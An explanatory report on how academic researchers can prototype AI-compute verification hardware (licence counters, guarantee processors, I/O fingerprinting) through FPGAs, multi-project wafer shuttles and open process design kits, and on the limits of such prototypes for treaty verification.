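# Academic access to chip fabrication and the limits of FPGA prototypes for AI verification hardware

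## How a design becomes a chip and what verification hardware must do

Verification hardware means circuits or devices that produce evidence about how someone uses AI chips, or that enforce limits on that use. These chips, called AI accelerators, do the arithmetic of neural networks; the graphics processors (GPUs) in large data centres are an example. Most proposals for verification hardware are meant for international agreements in which states that do not trust one another would accept limits on AI development, and each would want evidence that the others comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a separate facility, verified by both sides, for computations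 that must not reveal either side's secrets.

So far, most of this hardware exists on paper or as early prototypes. Academic researchers can rarely use the production lines that make leading accelerators. Instead, they use FPGAs, which are ready-made chips whose logic a user can reconfigure, or they share a manufacturing run with others, often on much older technology. How much such a prototype can prove depends on how many of the steps from written design to working chip it covers.

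### From code to silicon

One example is a small circuit with a counter that holds the number of operations an accelerator may still perform. A valid licence raises the number, each operation lowers it by one, and at zero the circuit blocks further work. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of circuits with such a counter into every accelerator.

Design starts with a specification, conventionally written in ordinary language. For a complex chip, it can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a January 2013 workshop of chip and software specialists. Engineers then describe the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), in code that defines which values the circuit stores and how each changes from one clock tick to the next. The counter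 needs only a few lines. The engineers test the code in a simulator on an ordinary computer, including difficult cases such as a licence arriving on the same tick as an operation. Simulation covers only the cases the engineers thought to try. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, for instance that the counter never lets an operation through at zero. Both methods check the design against its specification, though, and CCC and SRC note that a specification describes what the chip should do and leaves open what it should not do.

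Next, a synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist. The manual for OpenLane 2, an open-source set of chip design programs, defines a netlist as a circuit of logic cells. The cells are small standard parts, such as an inverter or a one-bit memory, and each library of them belongs to a particular manufacturing process. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) points out that most chip design companies own no factory and rely on foundries, companies that manufacture chips for other firms. Each process has a process design kit (PDK), which contains the foundry's rules, its models of how transistors behave and its cell libraries. A process belongs to a node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 130 nm or 7 nm. The length in the name is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means denser circuits. Synthesis ties the design to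 one process because the netlist is built from that process's cells. To move the counter from 130 nm to 7 nm, the engineers keep the RTL and redo everything after it.

During layout, software divides up the available area (floorplanning), places the cells, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the wires. The *Newcomers' Tutorial* for LibreLane, a current open-source tool, lists the steps in this order. The output is a file, typically in GDSII format, with the shapes for each layer of the chip.

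Before anyone pays for manufacture, the layout has to pass checks called sign-off. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) lists four. Design-rule checking confirms that the shapes meet the foundry's limits on widths and spacings. Layout-versus-schematic checking extracts the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the intended one. Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path to check that signals arrive before the next clock tick. Equivalence checking confirms that the netlist still computes what the RTL describes.

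Tapeout is the hand-over of the finished layout to the foundry. A mask maker then produces the mask set, the patterned plates from which the factory prints the layout onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. A single chip may have a dozen or more layers of metal with insulation between them. Masks are expensive, so universities usually share a set with other customers on a shuttle, a scheduled run for several designs. CCC and SRC observe that fabricators sometimes alter the layout at this stage to make it manufacturable, generally in consultation with the designers but possibly without their knowledge. After manufacture, the wafer is cut into chips, which are packaged and tested. When a university team gets its chips back, it first checks power, clock and reset, then runs software through a debugging port and compares the measurements with its predictions.

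Few student designs reach fabrication. *Croc* (2026) describes a course that teaches the whole path from design to chip, using open-source tools at 130 nm. Its 65 students completed 33 projects, and 30 produced a layout fit for manufacture. Eighteen became candidates for tapeout, and five were fabricated. The measurements reported so far come from one baseline chip.

The FPGA route leaves this path at synthesis. A field-programmable gate array is a finished chip with a large grid of small logic elements and switchable wiring between them. Engineers use a tool to translate the same RTL into settings for those elements, then load the settings as a configuration file. The counter then runs in real hardware without anyone drawing a chip layout, making masks or manufacturing a new chip. The teaching flow in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* uses FPGA prototypes to test start-up,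 the interaction of hardware and software, and physical connections, all of which can fail even after every subsystem has passed its simulation. Engineers can fix a mistake found at this stage by loading a new configuration file, whereas fixing it after tapeout may require new masks.

An inspector also has to examine both an FPGA's configuration file and the chip itself, because even a line-by-line reading of the file doesn't check the chip. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a US National Security Agency guide to FPGA security, has separate entries for an adversary who swaps the configuration file and one who modifies the FPGA family at the design stage.

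### The main forms of verification hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes functions built into AI chips from external devices that oversee them. Built-in functions reveal the most about what a chip is doing, but states might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. External devices can be added to accelerators already in use. Three of the forms below are built-in designs that Ansari (2026) compares in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* as ways to measure computation on the chip. Ansari judges that such measurement still needs research and development.

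Petrie proposes scattering thousands of licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, among the accelerator's ordinary logic. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the forwarding of a data packet, and prevents it unless a valid licence has arrived recently. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Ansari sees this redundancy as the design's strength, but its weakness is that every block is exposed on the chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

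A guarantee processor puts the checking in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source processor between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. It could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation without disclosing the exact amount. The chip and the processor share a protected enclosure, and tampering with it would erase the secret keys and, optionally, disable the AI chip permanently. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered circuits, but Ansari points out that it creates a single point of failure, and that published work has not yet dealt with the slowdown from passing all the chip's traffic through one processor.

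Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has performance counters that record arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links. A regulator could require these figures to be reported, or have the manufacturer add logic that stops the chip when a count reaches a licensed maximum. This is the cheapest of the built-in options because the counters are already in the silicon. Ansari also considers it the weakest against a determined opponent, because firmware (the low-level software that runs on the device) can access the counters, which were designed for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Ansari would reserve it for domestic regulation with cooperative data-centre operators.

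Separate devices monitor the accelerator's connections. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers a device in a spare expansion slot of the host server, which might read the accelerator's memory, and another that replaces the network card. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world. It would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data that passes, and an inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. Such devices depend less on the accelerator's maker, but they register only what crosses the connection. This last design aims to stop the results of a hidden computation from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but does not directly prevent the computation. It relies on separate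 physical monitoring to make sure that no other link exists.

### Five claims about a prototype

A prototype of any of these designs may have to support five different claims. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a good result on one may be irrelevant to another.

1. The logic does what its specification states. For the counter, a team could load the RTL onto an FPGA, send it a mixture of valid and forged licences, and record whether only the valid ones raise the allowance. A pass supports the claim for the inputs that the team tried. It does not exclude an additional function that only a rare input would trigger, and CCC and SRC warn that tests against reference behaviour generally miss deliberately hidden functions of that sort.

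2. Its cost in area, speed and power is acceptable. Evidence can come from a completed layout. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), a comparison of design software for chips in particle physics, takes area, power, maximum frequency and timing slack (the margin by which signals beat the clock) from layouts in an open 130 nm kit, after the routing of the wires. The power figures rest on switching activity in simulation. All such numbers belong to the process for which the software drew the layout.

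3. It resists physical interference. Here the evidence comes from finished devices that experts have tried to break. FIPS 140, an American certification scheme for cryptographic hardware, includes physical defences, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with its highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older device from one of the same makers, IBM, had fallen to an attack. How the four would fare against a state was unclear.

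4. The manufactured part matches the published design. Inspectors can strip a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout file. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied images of this kind from four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. At every node they found cells with different logical functions that looked alike in the images, so a visual match does not rule out a substitution.

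5. A manufacturer can build it into a commercial accelerator. Amazon's use of its own network card in Nvidia's NVL72 server racks, which Petrie and Aarne mention, is evidence that an outside party can replace one component of a leading system. It carries little weight for circuits inside the accelerator chip. Those require substantial work by the accelerator's designers, as Petrie acknowledges for the security blocks.

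### Why a treaty partner needs stronger evidence

A company that tests its own product mostly guards against mistakes. It has the specification, the RTL, the layout and a contract with the foundry, and it loses money if the chip fails. CCC and SRC found that industry invests heavily in checking that a chip performs as intended and pays much less attention to whether it does anything else. They add that factory tests include no way to find circuits that someone has secretly added.

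A treaty partner has far less to rely on, because the accelerators belong to the other side and stand in its buildings. The other side may have laboratories that can open and edit chips, and perhaps influence over a designer or a factory. It also benefits if it can break the rules while the hardware certifies its compliance. Domestic regulation is easier. Petrie and Aarne think that software protected by today's chip security features might suffice there, since a company could hardly hide a major effort to defeat it. They do not expect those features to withstand sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access.

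The state that hosts the hardware also has to worry that the hardware leaks secrets or could shut down its data centres. A neutral inspector with full access would solve much of this problem, but Petrie and colleagues argue that major powers are very unlikely to agree on one. They conclude that the hardware must be open to audit by everybody and robust against tampering by states. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on any processor that both sides would have to trust. One reason they give is that *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available protections from design through manufacture and found that no single one is sufficient. In the Cankaya design, the inspector receives only fingerprints, and the operator can watch the same link through a passive optical splitter to confirm that nothing else goes out.

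A company about to launch a product may therefore need to know little more than that the logic works and the cost is acceptable. Those two findings are of little use to the treaty partner unless the chip in the rack was also made from the design the partner reviewed and nobody has tampered with it since.

*Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (Schneier, 2022) reports that the National Security Agency sets the level of assurance for custom military chips by the national impact of a failure or subversion and by how critical the component is. Verification hardware for an AI treaty could rank high on both and so need even stronger assurance. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require states to power off AI hardware whenever the available methods could not give sufficient assurance about its use.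 A data centre would therefore sit idle if the evidence about its use were too weak, and false evidence could conceal a prohibited training run.

Verification hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari treats commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and states as separate classes of attacker, and argues that even a state could not edit thousands of chips one at a time. A back door added at the design stage or in the foundry is the greater danger, because it would affect a whole production run. Against states, Ansari proposes a standard of tamper evidence, modeled on nuclear inspection, under which interference must leave signs that inspectors can find. Petrie and Aarne also accept a tamper-evident enclosure for checking past use. A binding promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

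Tamper evidence also lets inspectors work from samples. If an opponent has altered a fraction *p* of the devices and inspectors examine *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues apply this formula to records of network traffic, where 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting in 0.1% of records. If one chip in a hundred were altered, inspecting 300 would give about a 95% chance of picking an altered one. The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise an altered chip under the microscope, but the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found show that they can miss one.

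## How multi-project wafer shuttles work

A mask set costs the same whether the foundry makes forty chips from it or a million. A company can spread that cost over its sales, but a university that needs a few dozen chips cannot. On a shuttle, also called a multi-project wafer (MPW) run, customers share a mask set and each pays only for its part. Europractice is an EU-funded broker that books space at foundries for universities and research institutes, which submitted 753 designs through it in 2025. Its *Activity Report* (2026) puts the price of a shuttle place at 5–10% of what a run for a single customer would cost.

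### From booking to delivery

Before a team can draw a layout, it usually has to sign an agreement to get the process design kit (PDK), which most foundries treat as confidential. Muse Semiconductor, a Californian broker that works only with the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, requires two non-disclosure agreements, one with Muse and one that also includes TSMC. A further contract covers TSMC's cell libraries and memories. The Cooper Union, a New York college, signed a three-way agreement of this kind for a 65 nm process.

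The team then reserves an area on a particular run. These are the dates of three 65 nm runs for small designs, from Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026*:

| Step | March run | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve before | 25 Nov 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 25 Jul 2026 |
| Sign quote or order before | 9 Jan 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 18 Sep 2026 |
| Submit trial layout | 27 Jan 2026 | 4 Aug 2026 | 6 Oct 2026 |
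| Submit final layout | 24 Feb 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 | 3 Nov 2026 |
| Tapeout | 10 Mar 2026 | 15 Sep 2026 | 17 Nov 2026 |
| Estimated shipment | 22 May 2026 | 27 Nov 2026 | 29 Jan 2027 |

Registering does not guarantee a place. Europractice warns that several TSMC shuttles are extremely full and that it may have to start a waiting list. Runs can also disappear from the calendar, as one 65 nm run did in January 2026.

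The trial layout gives the broker time to find errors. For Europractice's 2021 runs in gallium nitride, a material for power electronics, the *2021 GaN IC Power Electronics run schedule* set out a four-week exchange. Teams were to submit a first version at the registration deadline, receive comments a week later, send a corrected version a week after that, receive a second set of comments, and deliver a layout free of design-rule errors in the fourth week. On runs at the American foundry GlobalFoundries, a team without a clean layout by tapeout owes a cancellation fee. Muse lets customers withdraw free of charge until the final layout is due, a week before tapeout.

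The broker then merges small designs by buying one of the foundry's standard blocks and filling it with several customers' layouts, each inside its own protective border. The foundry arranges all the blocks on one mask set. If a design includes a circuit licensed from another company, that company may send the circuit's layout directly to TSMC, which inserts it. Europractice asks for such designs two weeks early. The team may never hold the complete layout of its own chip, in which case it could not fully check microscope images of the finished chip against the design.

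Manufacturing the March run was due to take about ten weeks from tapeout to shipment, so a team that reserved on the last possible day would have waited almost six months for its chips. Other processes are slower. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) gives processing times of six to eight months at IHP, a German research institute with its own production line.

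After manufacture, the wafers are sawn into individual bare chips, called dies, and each customer receives only its own. Muse can deliver a whole wafer, but it removes the other customers' designs first. The standard delivery is 40 dies from most IHP runs, 20 from the IHP run that Grabinski announced, and 50 from the European foundry X-FAB. Muse supplies 100 dies from 300 mm wafer processes and 40 from 200 mm wafer processes.

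Europractice delivers dies unpackaged and untested by default. A packaging company can mount them and connect their contacts for an extra charge, and the team does the testing. A single dead chip could be the result of a manufacturing defect or a design mistake, but if all forty fail in the same way, the design is probably at fault.

### What a place costs

Leaving aside the broker's margin, a project pays roughly

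price ≈ (*M* + *W*) × *a* / *A* + *P* + *T*

where *M* is the cost of the mask set, *W* the cost of making the wafers, *A* the total area that customers have booked, and *P* and *T* the project's own packaging and testing. The charged area *a* is the size of the design or the minimum for that run, whichever is larger.

IHP's price per mm² for open-source designs falls as customers together book more area. In Europractice's 2026 list, the basic process costs €1,500 per mm² once total bookings exceed 100 mm², and €1,000 once they exceed 150 mm². Income at either threshold is €150,000, as one would expect if IHP were dividing a fixed cost of about that size among its customers.

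*CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle* (Wong and Omid-Zohoor, 2026) describes TSMC's 28 nm process as a mature node. At Europractice's discounted rate, the first square millimetre on this process costs €8,509 and each further 0.1 mm² costs €834, so a 2 mm² test chip costs €8,509 + 10 × €834 = €16,849 before packaging and test. The same chip would cost about €19,800 at the standard rate. At 65 nm, the same area would cost €7,291 with the discount. Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* restricts discounts to academic and research institutions that are in the EU or certain other countries and have paid an annual membership fee.

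Wong and Omid-Zohoor describe a subsidised shuttle run by a US research network, the Northwest AI Hub, which pays more than $1.1 million for the full 28 nm mask set. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips that run a fixed language model, gives a higher estimate of $2–3 million for such a mask set and puts a finished wafer at $4,500. A dozen wafers would add only $54,000, so the masks account for nearly all the cost of a small private run. Even at $1.1 million, the masks cost more than fifty times as much as the place on the shuttle. TSMC advertises savings of up to 90% on its *CyberShuttle* page, but a 2 mm² design saves more than that because it takes up so little of the mask.

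Minimum charges make very small circuits expensive for their size. On a regular X-FAB run, a customer with a 1 mm² design pays for 10 mm², which costs at least €10,800 on one common 0.18 µm process at the discounted rate. In 2003 Europractice introduced mini@sic, its scheme for reselling a standard block in smaller pieces. On the same X-FAB process, a piece about 1.5 mm on each side costs €5,300.

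Teams that need more chips than a shuttle provides can use a multi-level mask run, an option between a shuttle and a full mask set. Each mask carries the patterns for four layers of one customer's chip, so the run needs a quarter as many masks as a full set. The customer chooses the date and gets a few hundred prototypes. Europractice offers these runs only at IHP and X-FAB.

### Limits on what researchers can test

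Shuttles also limit the size of each design. Wong and Omid-Zohoor expect blocks of up to about 4 × 4 mm on their 28 nm run. Several GlobalFoundries processes allow sides of up to 11 mm, or 121 mm². The smaller of the language-model chips costed in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* would occupy 520 mm². A shuttle can therefore carry a licence counter and a small processor to test it, but not the data-centre accelerator that the counter is meant to control.

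The shuttle schedule makes bugs slow and expensive to fix. Suppose a team received its chips from the March run on 22 May and found a bug in June. Reservations for the September run had closed on 25 May, probably before anyone had packaged a die. Europractice does not accept backup reservations, so the team could not have held a place as a precaution. The next run for small designs was in November, with delivery at the end of January 2027. The corrected chips would arrive eight months after the first ones, and the team would pay for the area again.

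Customers also learn little about variation between chips from a few dozen samples. Even with identical masks, transistors differ slightly across a wafer, between wafers, and between batches made months apart. A shuttle customer mostly sees the differences within one batch. Muse's standard samples come from wafers made at the process's typical settings. Muse also offers wafers with deliberately faster or slower transistors, each at the price of an additional wafer.

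The number of dies also limits how precisely their variation can be estimated. If a quantity such as a circuit's maximum speed is normally distributed, the standard error of its estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(*n* − 1)) of the standard deviation itself. That is 16% with 20 dies, 11% with 40 and 7% with 100, provided the dies are a random sample. This is precise enough for a first estimate of the variation within a batch, but testing more dies from that batch would not show how the next batch will differ. An inspector trying to recognise altered chips by their power draw would need to know the variation across batches, or might mistake ordinary differences for tampering.

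Rare faults are harder still to measure. If all 40 dies pass a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. With 100 dies, the bound is 3%. Petrie's off-switch design calls for thousands of security blocks on every accelerator, so even a fault rate of one block in a thousand would mean several faulty blocks on each chip. A team could put a thousand copies of the block on its test die, giving it 40,000 to measure. This would help with faults that occur at random in individual copies, but the team would still have only 40 dies for measuring how chips differ from one another.

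Some shuttles restrict who may handle the chips. Wong and Omid-Zohoor admit only US entities to their 28 nm run. All the silicon must stay in the United States, so a foreign treaty partner could not take one of the chips home to examine it.

### The organisations that run shuttles

University shuttles grew out of a chip design course that Lynn Conway, a researcher at Xerox, taught at MIT in 1978. According to Conway's *The MPC Adventures* (1982), students spent seven weeks on lectures and seven on projects. Conway sent their layouts over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, to colleagues in California, who merged them into one large layout. The chips came back about six weeks after the course ended. Some worked, and the faults in several others exposed gaps in the design method and the textbook.

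Conway's group repeated the exercise a year later with about a dozen universities. This run, MPC79, combined 82 projects by 124 designers on two mask sets. The University of Michigan's *VLSI Timeline* gives 4 December 1979 as the design deadline and 2 January 1980, 29 days later, as the date the packaged chips shipped. Each project cost a few hundred dollars, when masks and wafers for a single prototype typically cost $15,000–20,000 and took three or four months. The next run, in spring 1980, included a prototype encryption chip by Ron Rivest of MIT, so researchers used shuttles to test security hardware almost from the start.

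In 1981 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began paying the University of Southern California to offer shared wafer runs as a regular service, called MOSIS. Since 2023 the service has operated as MOSIS 2.0, part of a Defense Department programme. Its *About Us* page gives totals of 1,706 designs in the year to June 1985 and more than 60,000 by the end of the 2000s. *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy* (James, 2026) reports that MOSIS 2.0 offers more than 35 shuttles and access to seven university fabrication laboratories. An agreement with GlobalFoundries now lets its customers move from a shared run to full production. Universities can sometimes get a place for free. MOSIS 2.0 supports the defence company Northrop Grumman's design competition for university researchers, which took proposals until 23 November 2026. Northrop Grumman pays to fabricate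 the selected designs, and their teams also receive $10,000–20,000 in research funding.

France had its own service, CMP in Grenoble, from 1981. Baas's *Multi-Project Wafer (MPW) Organizations* lists its nominal turnaround as 11 weeks for ordinary processes and 16–24 weeks for advanced ones, including packaging. The Grenoble service is now CIME-P, a Europractice partner. Europractice's *About us* page describes it as having access to processes from STMicroelectronics, ams and EM Microelectronic. Up to thirty clients can share one of its wafers, according to Minatec's *Multi-project circuit prototyping at CIME Nanotech*.

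CMP also helped run EUROCHIP, a European Commission programme that began in 1989 by giving 50 universities design software and access to shared runs. Europractice succeeded it in 1995 and now serves more than 600 institutions. It sells places on shared runs for processes from 0.35 µm down to 7 nm, along with cheaper design software and training courses. It is also piloting a scheme for undergraduates that puts several students' circuits on one die. Its current EU funding runs until September 2028 (Tyndall, *Europractice 2.0 secures EU funding until September 2028*).

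Muse, founded in 2018, offers universities shared blocks as small as 1 mm² on popular TSMC processes and handles applications for TSMC's more advanced processes. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026), a workshop report, cites an estimate that a minimum order through Europractice or Muse costs $5,000 or $6,250, depending on the process. GS Microelectronics, a chip design and manufacturing company, bought Muse in October 2025. Evertiq's *GSME acquires Muse Semiconductor* (2025) reports that the shuttle service will continue.

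American researchers still lack a single reliable way to get chips made. In *Federal Investments in Semiconductor Fabs Should Include Researcher Access*, Khan calls US support for shuttles fragmented and subject to the foundries' commercial priorities. Khan proposes requiring any chip factory that receives federal subsidies to offer researchers free or cheap shuttle runs every quarter, on both mature and leading-edge processes.

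## What open process design kits contain and allow

Most shuttle customers first sign an agreement that protects the foundry's process design kit (PDK). McGuire's *Changing the Chip Industry* calls the kit the most important document a designer needs. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater began publishing a kit for a 130 nm process called SKY130. It was the industry's first open-source kit from a foundry, according to Kosier's *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK*. GlobalFoundries and IHP have since published open-source kits of their own.

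With an open kit, an inspector could take the published RTL of a verification circuit, repeat every design step and compare the result with the layout sent to the factory. The drawback is that the processes with open kits belong to generations that were new around 2000.

### One gate through the kit

A two-input NAND gate outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. SkyWater's *sky130_fd_sc_hd__nand2* describes one such gate, which has inputs A and B, output Y, and four transistors.

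Anyone who draws those transistors must follow the kit's layout rules. The kit also lists the thickness and electrical properties of the layers, so that software can estimate how much the wiring slows a signal.

Transistor models are parameters for SPICE, the standard type of circuit simulator. The designer of the gate simulates its four transistors and records how quickly the output switches and how much energy that takes. Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students*, describe a course at ETH Zurich in which 19 students did this for cells of their own. They had to supply five kinds of file for each cell:

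| File | Content for a NAND gate | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Verilog | Y is 0 only when A and B are both 1 | Simulating the netlist |
| LIB | Delay and power | Synthesis and timing analysis |
| LEF | Outline and positions of A, B and Y | Placement and routing |
| SPICE/CDL | The four transistors and their connections | Comparing layout with circuit |
| GDSII | The shapes on every layer | The final layout |

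Scripts called decks run the sign-off checks on the finished drawing. A NAND gate is too weak to drive a wire on a circuit board, so the kit includes larger input-output cells for the edge of the chip, which also protect it from static electricity. Ready-made blocks of SRAM, a fast memory that loses its contents without power, take much less space than memory built from standard cells.

### What researchers may publish

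*Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz, talk, April 2026) showed the same type of four-input gate in two processes. The IHP version measures 5.76 × 4.22 µm. For GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process, which requires a non-disclosure agreement, the slide gives the size as "YY" by "ZZ".

Their group also has a clock generator that other researchers have repeatedly asked to use. To share a version for a confidential process, the group needs permission from the foundry and the owner of the cell library. It also needs permission from the vendor of the design software, because most academic licences forbid sharing the software's output. Getting these permissions takes six months on average, and the group has to start again for each new recipient.

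RTL usually contains no foundry data, so its designers can publish it even if they manufacture the chip in a confidential process. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, explained on the blog bunniestudios that the start-up Cramium planned to publish the RTL of the cryptographic circuits and one processor in a 22 nm security chip, but not the shapes on the masks. Some of the logic would also remain closed, because a proprietary Arm generator produced the connections between the chip's blocks. Outsiders could check the open blocks for mistakes but could not reproduce the layout.

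A team using an open kit can publish its netlist, cells, scripts and layout. Students at Berkeley released their design scripts and course materials for SKY130, and students at North Carolina State University contributed improvements to the kit itself (Cadence, 2025). All three foundries license their open kits under Apache 2.0, which allows modification and commercial use as long as the copyright notices stay in place.

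### Rebuilding a layout from its source

Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Basilisk* that a fully open design process would let anyone verify a chip step by step without blindly trusting its suppliers. An inspector would download the RTL, the timing targets, the scripts and the kit, run the tools, and subtract the new layout from the submitted one, layer by layer, so that any shapes left over are differences. The two files will rarely be identical even when the layouts match, because GDSII stores dates.

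Reproducing a chip layout exactly requires the same version of everything used to produce it, since a small change in one tool can move thousands of cells. IHP requires teams on its open-source shuttle to state the exact kit version they used and link to their design data (*Open-Silicon-MPW*, 2026). *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* (2026) calls for open hardware projects to manage and track their dependencies automatically.

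If the shapes don't match, the inspector can extract the circuit from the submitted layout and try to prove that it computes what the RTL describes. This check would expose an added function but could miss a change that doesn't affect the logic, such as a wire moved to make a secret key easier to pick up from outside the chip.

Closed components can interrupt a mostly open design process. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a chip that its designers laid out entirely with open tools. They still needed commercial software for the final checks because the foundry's decks for those checks had no open version.

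If a process is confidential, an inspector could sign the foundry's confidentiality agreements and rebuild the layout in private. But other governments would have to trust the inspector's result, and the foundry might refuse to give its design kit to a foreign inspector.

Huang points out that even if the layouts match, someone could swap the chips between the foundry and the finished product. Published RTL helps somewhat, including for chips from confidential processes. An inspector can feed random inputs to both the chip and a simulation and look for differences. The inspector can also raise the clock speed until a block fails and check whether the expected path failed first, since extra circuitry would slow the wires it was attached to. Huang says that such tests limit what an attacker could hide but cannot guarantee that nothing is hidden.

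### The three manufacturable kits

SKY130 has the best selection of standard cells. *SkyWater Foundry Provided Standard Cell Libraries* lists seven libraries, including one for high density and one for 5 V circuits. The kit also has areas for building SRAM and flash memory. On Cadence's shuttle, customers can add ReRAM, which keeps its contents without power. A licence counter could use this kind of memory so that switching the chip off and on doesn't restore an old allowance. SkyWater has mass-produced commercial chips on the underlying process, but its documentation still labels the open kit an "experimental preview", intended for test chips rather than production.

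GF180MCU, from GlobalFoundries, is a 180 nm kit for higher voltages, though Benini and colleagues note that its transistors are really 500 nm devices. When Google (2022) announced the kit, it included components for 3.3 to 10 V and SRAM blocks of up to 512 bytes. It also has eFuses, tiny links that a chip can blow only once. A verification device could use them to store its identity or record a permanent shutdown. Ansell (2025), in *Tiny Tapeout*, describes a GF180MCU test chip with two blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust (the protected circuitry on which a chip's secure start-up depends). The blocks only connect one serial link to another. In 2026 Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* reported the first working chip from a new shuttle on this process.

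IHP's SG13G2 is a 130 nm BiCMOS process, which combines CMOS transistors with faster bipolar ones for radio and analogue circuits. *IHP Open PDK* (Kuusela and Niemi) gives a top frequency of 350 GHz for the bipolar transistors. Digital logic on the same process runs thousands of times slower. The standard cell library has 84 cells, and IHP also provides SRAM blocks. One published chip, Basilisk, uses 24 of these blocks for a total of 114 KiB.

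### Open tools and measured chips

The usual open tools are Yosys for synthesis, OpenROAD for placing cells and routing wires, and KLayout, Magic and Netgen for the checks. LibreLane runs tools like these in sequence. Version 3.0, released in 2026, was its first major release since Efabless, the shuttle company that developed its predecessor, closed. The FOSSi Foundation (2026) reports that designers have already used its new full-chip mode on IHP and GlobalFoundries processes.

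Basilisk is the largest chip that Sauter and colleagues know of from an entirely open process. It measures 34 mm², and its 64-bit processor can run Linux and uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. At its normal 1.2 V, it reaches 62 MHz, about a fifth below the 77 MHz the team estimated after synthesis, before layout. At 1.64 V, it reaches 102 MHz. MLEM, a microcontroller smaller than Basilisk, ran at its estimated 80 MHz. To compare Basilisk with a related chip made with commercial tools, the team expressed each clock period in gate delays. Basilisk's period was 51 gate delays and the other chip's was 46, so Basilisk was about 11% slower by this measure.

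The choice of software and cells can matter more than that. When the Basilisk team improved its synthesis tools, the estimated clock speed rose from 33 to 77 MHz and the logic shrank by more than a third. Castañeda and colleagues kept the process and the RTL fixed and changed only the cell library. For a circuit that multiplies an 8 × 8 matrix by a vector, the students' library, later improved by their lecturers, cut the cell area from 1.42 to 0.92 mm² and the energy by 39%, but lengthened the clock period by 3%. These results come from layouts, though two fabricated chips with earlier versions of the cells have passed their first tests. If a team reports that a security block adds 5% to an accelerator's area, a different library could therefore change that figure noticeably.

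None of this shows how often open designs fail once fabricated. Sauter and colleagues report the average leakage power of ten packaged chips but not how many chips did not work.

### What fits in a square millimetre at 130 nm

Engineers measure the size of digital circuits in gate equivalents, each equal to the area of a small NAND gate. In SKY130's high-density library, this gate is 1.38 µm wide and 2.72 µm high, or 3.75 µm². A square millimetre completely covered with these gates would hold 266,000, but wiring needs space too, and SkyWater quotes 160,000 or more after routing. Whole chips may be less dense. Basilisk averages 78,000 gate equivalents per mm², partly because IHP's standard cells are larger and partly because the total area includes the edge of the chip.

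These estimates use SkyWater's figure of 160,000. The first two gate counts are assumptions based on typical designs, and the others come from Sauter and colleagues.

| Circuit | Gate equivalents | Area |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 15,000 | 0.09 mm² |
| Small 32-bit RISC-V core | 25,000 | 0.16 mm² |
| MLEM microcontroller, logic only | 102,000 | 0.64 mm² |
| Basilisk, logic only | 1,140,000 | 7.1 mm² |

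A cipher and a small core fit easily, with room for a licence counter. A root of trust is harder to fit because it also needs memory for its software and keys. Basilisk's 64 KiB cache takes up 12.5% of the area inside the ring of input-output cells, or at most 4.3 mm². At that density, a square millimetre holds about 15 KiB. The logic of a simple root of trust might fit in the space, but it would leave almost no room for its memory.

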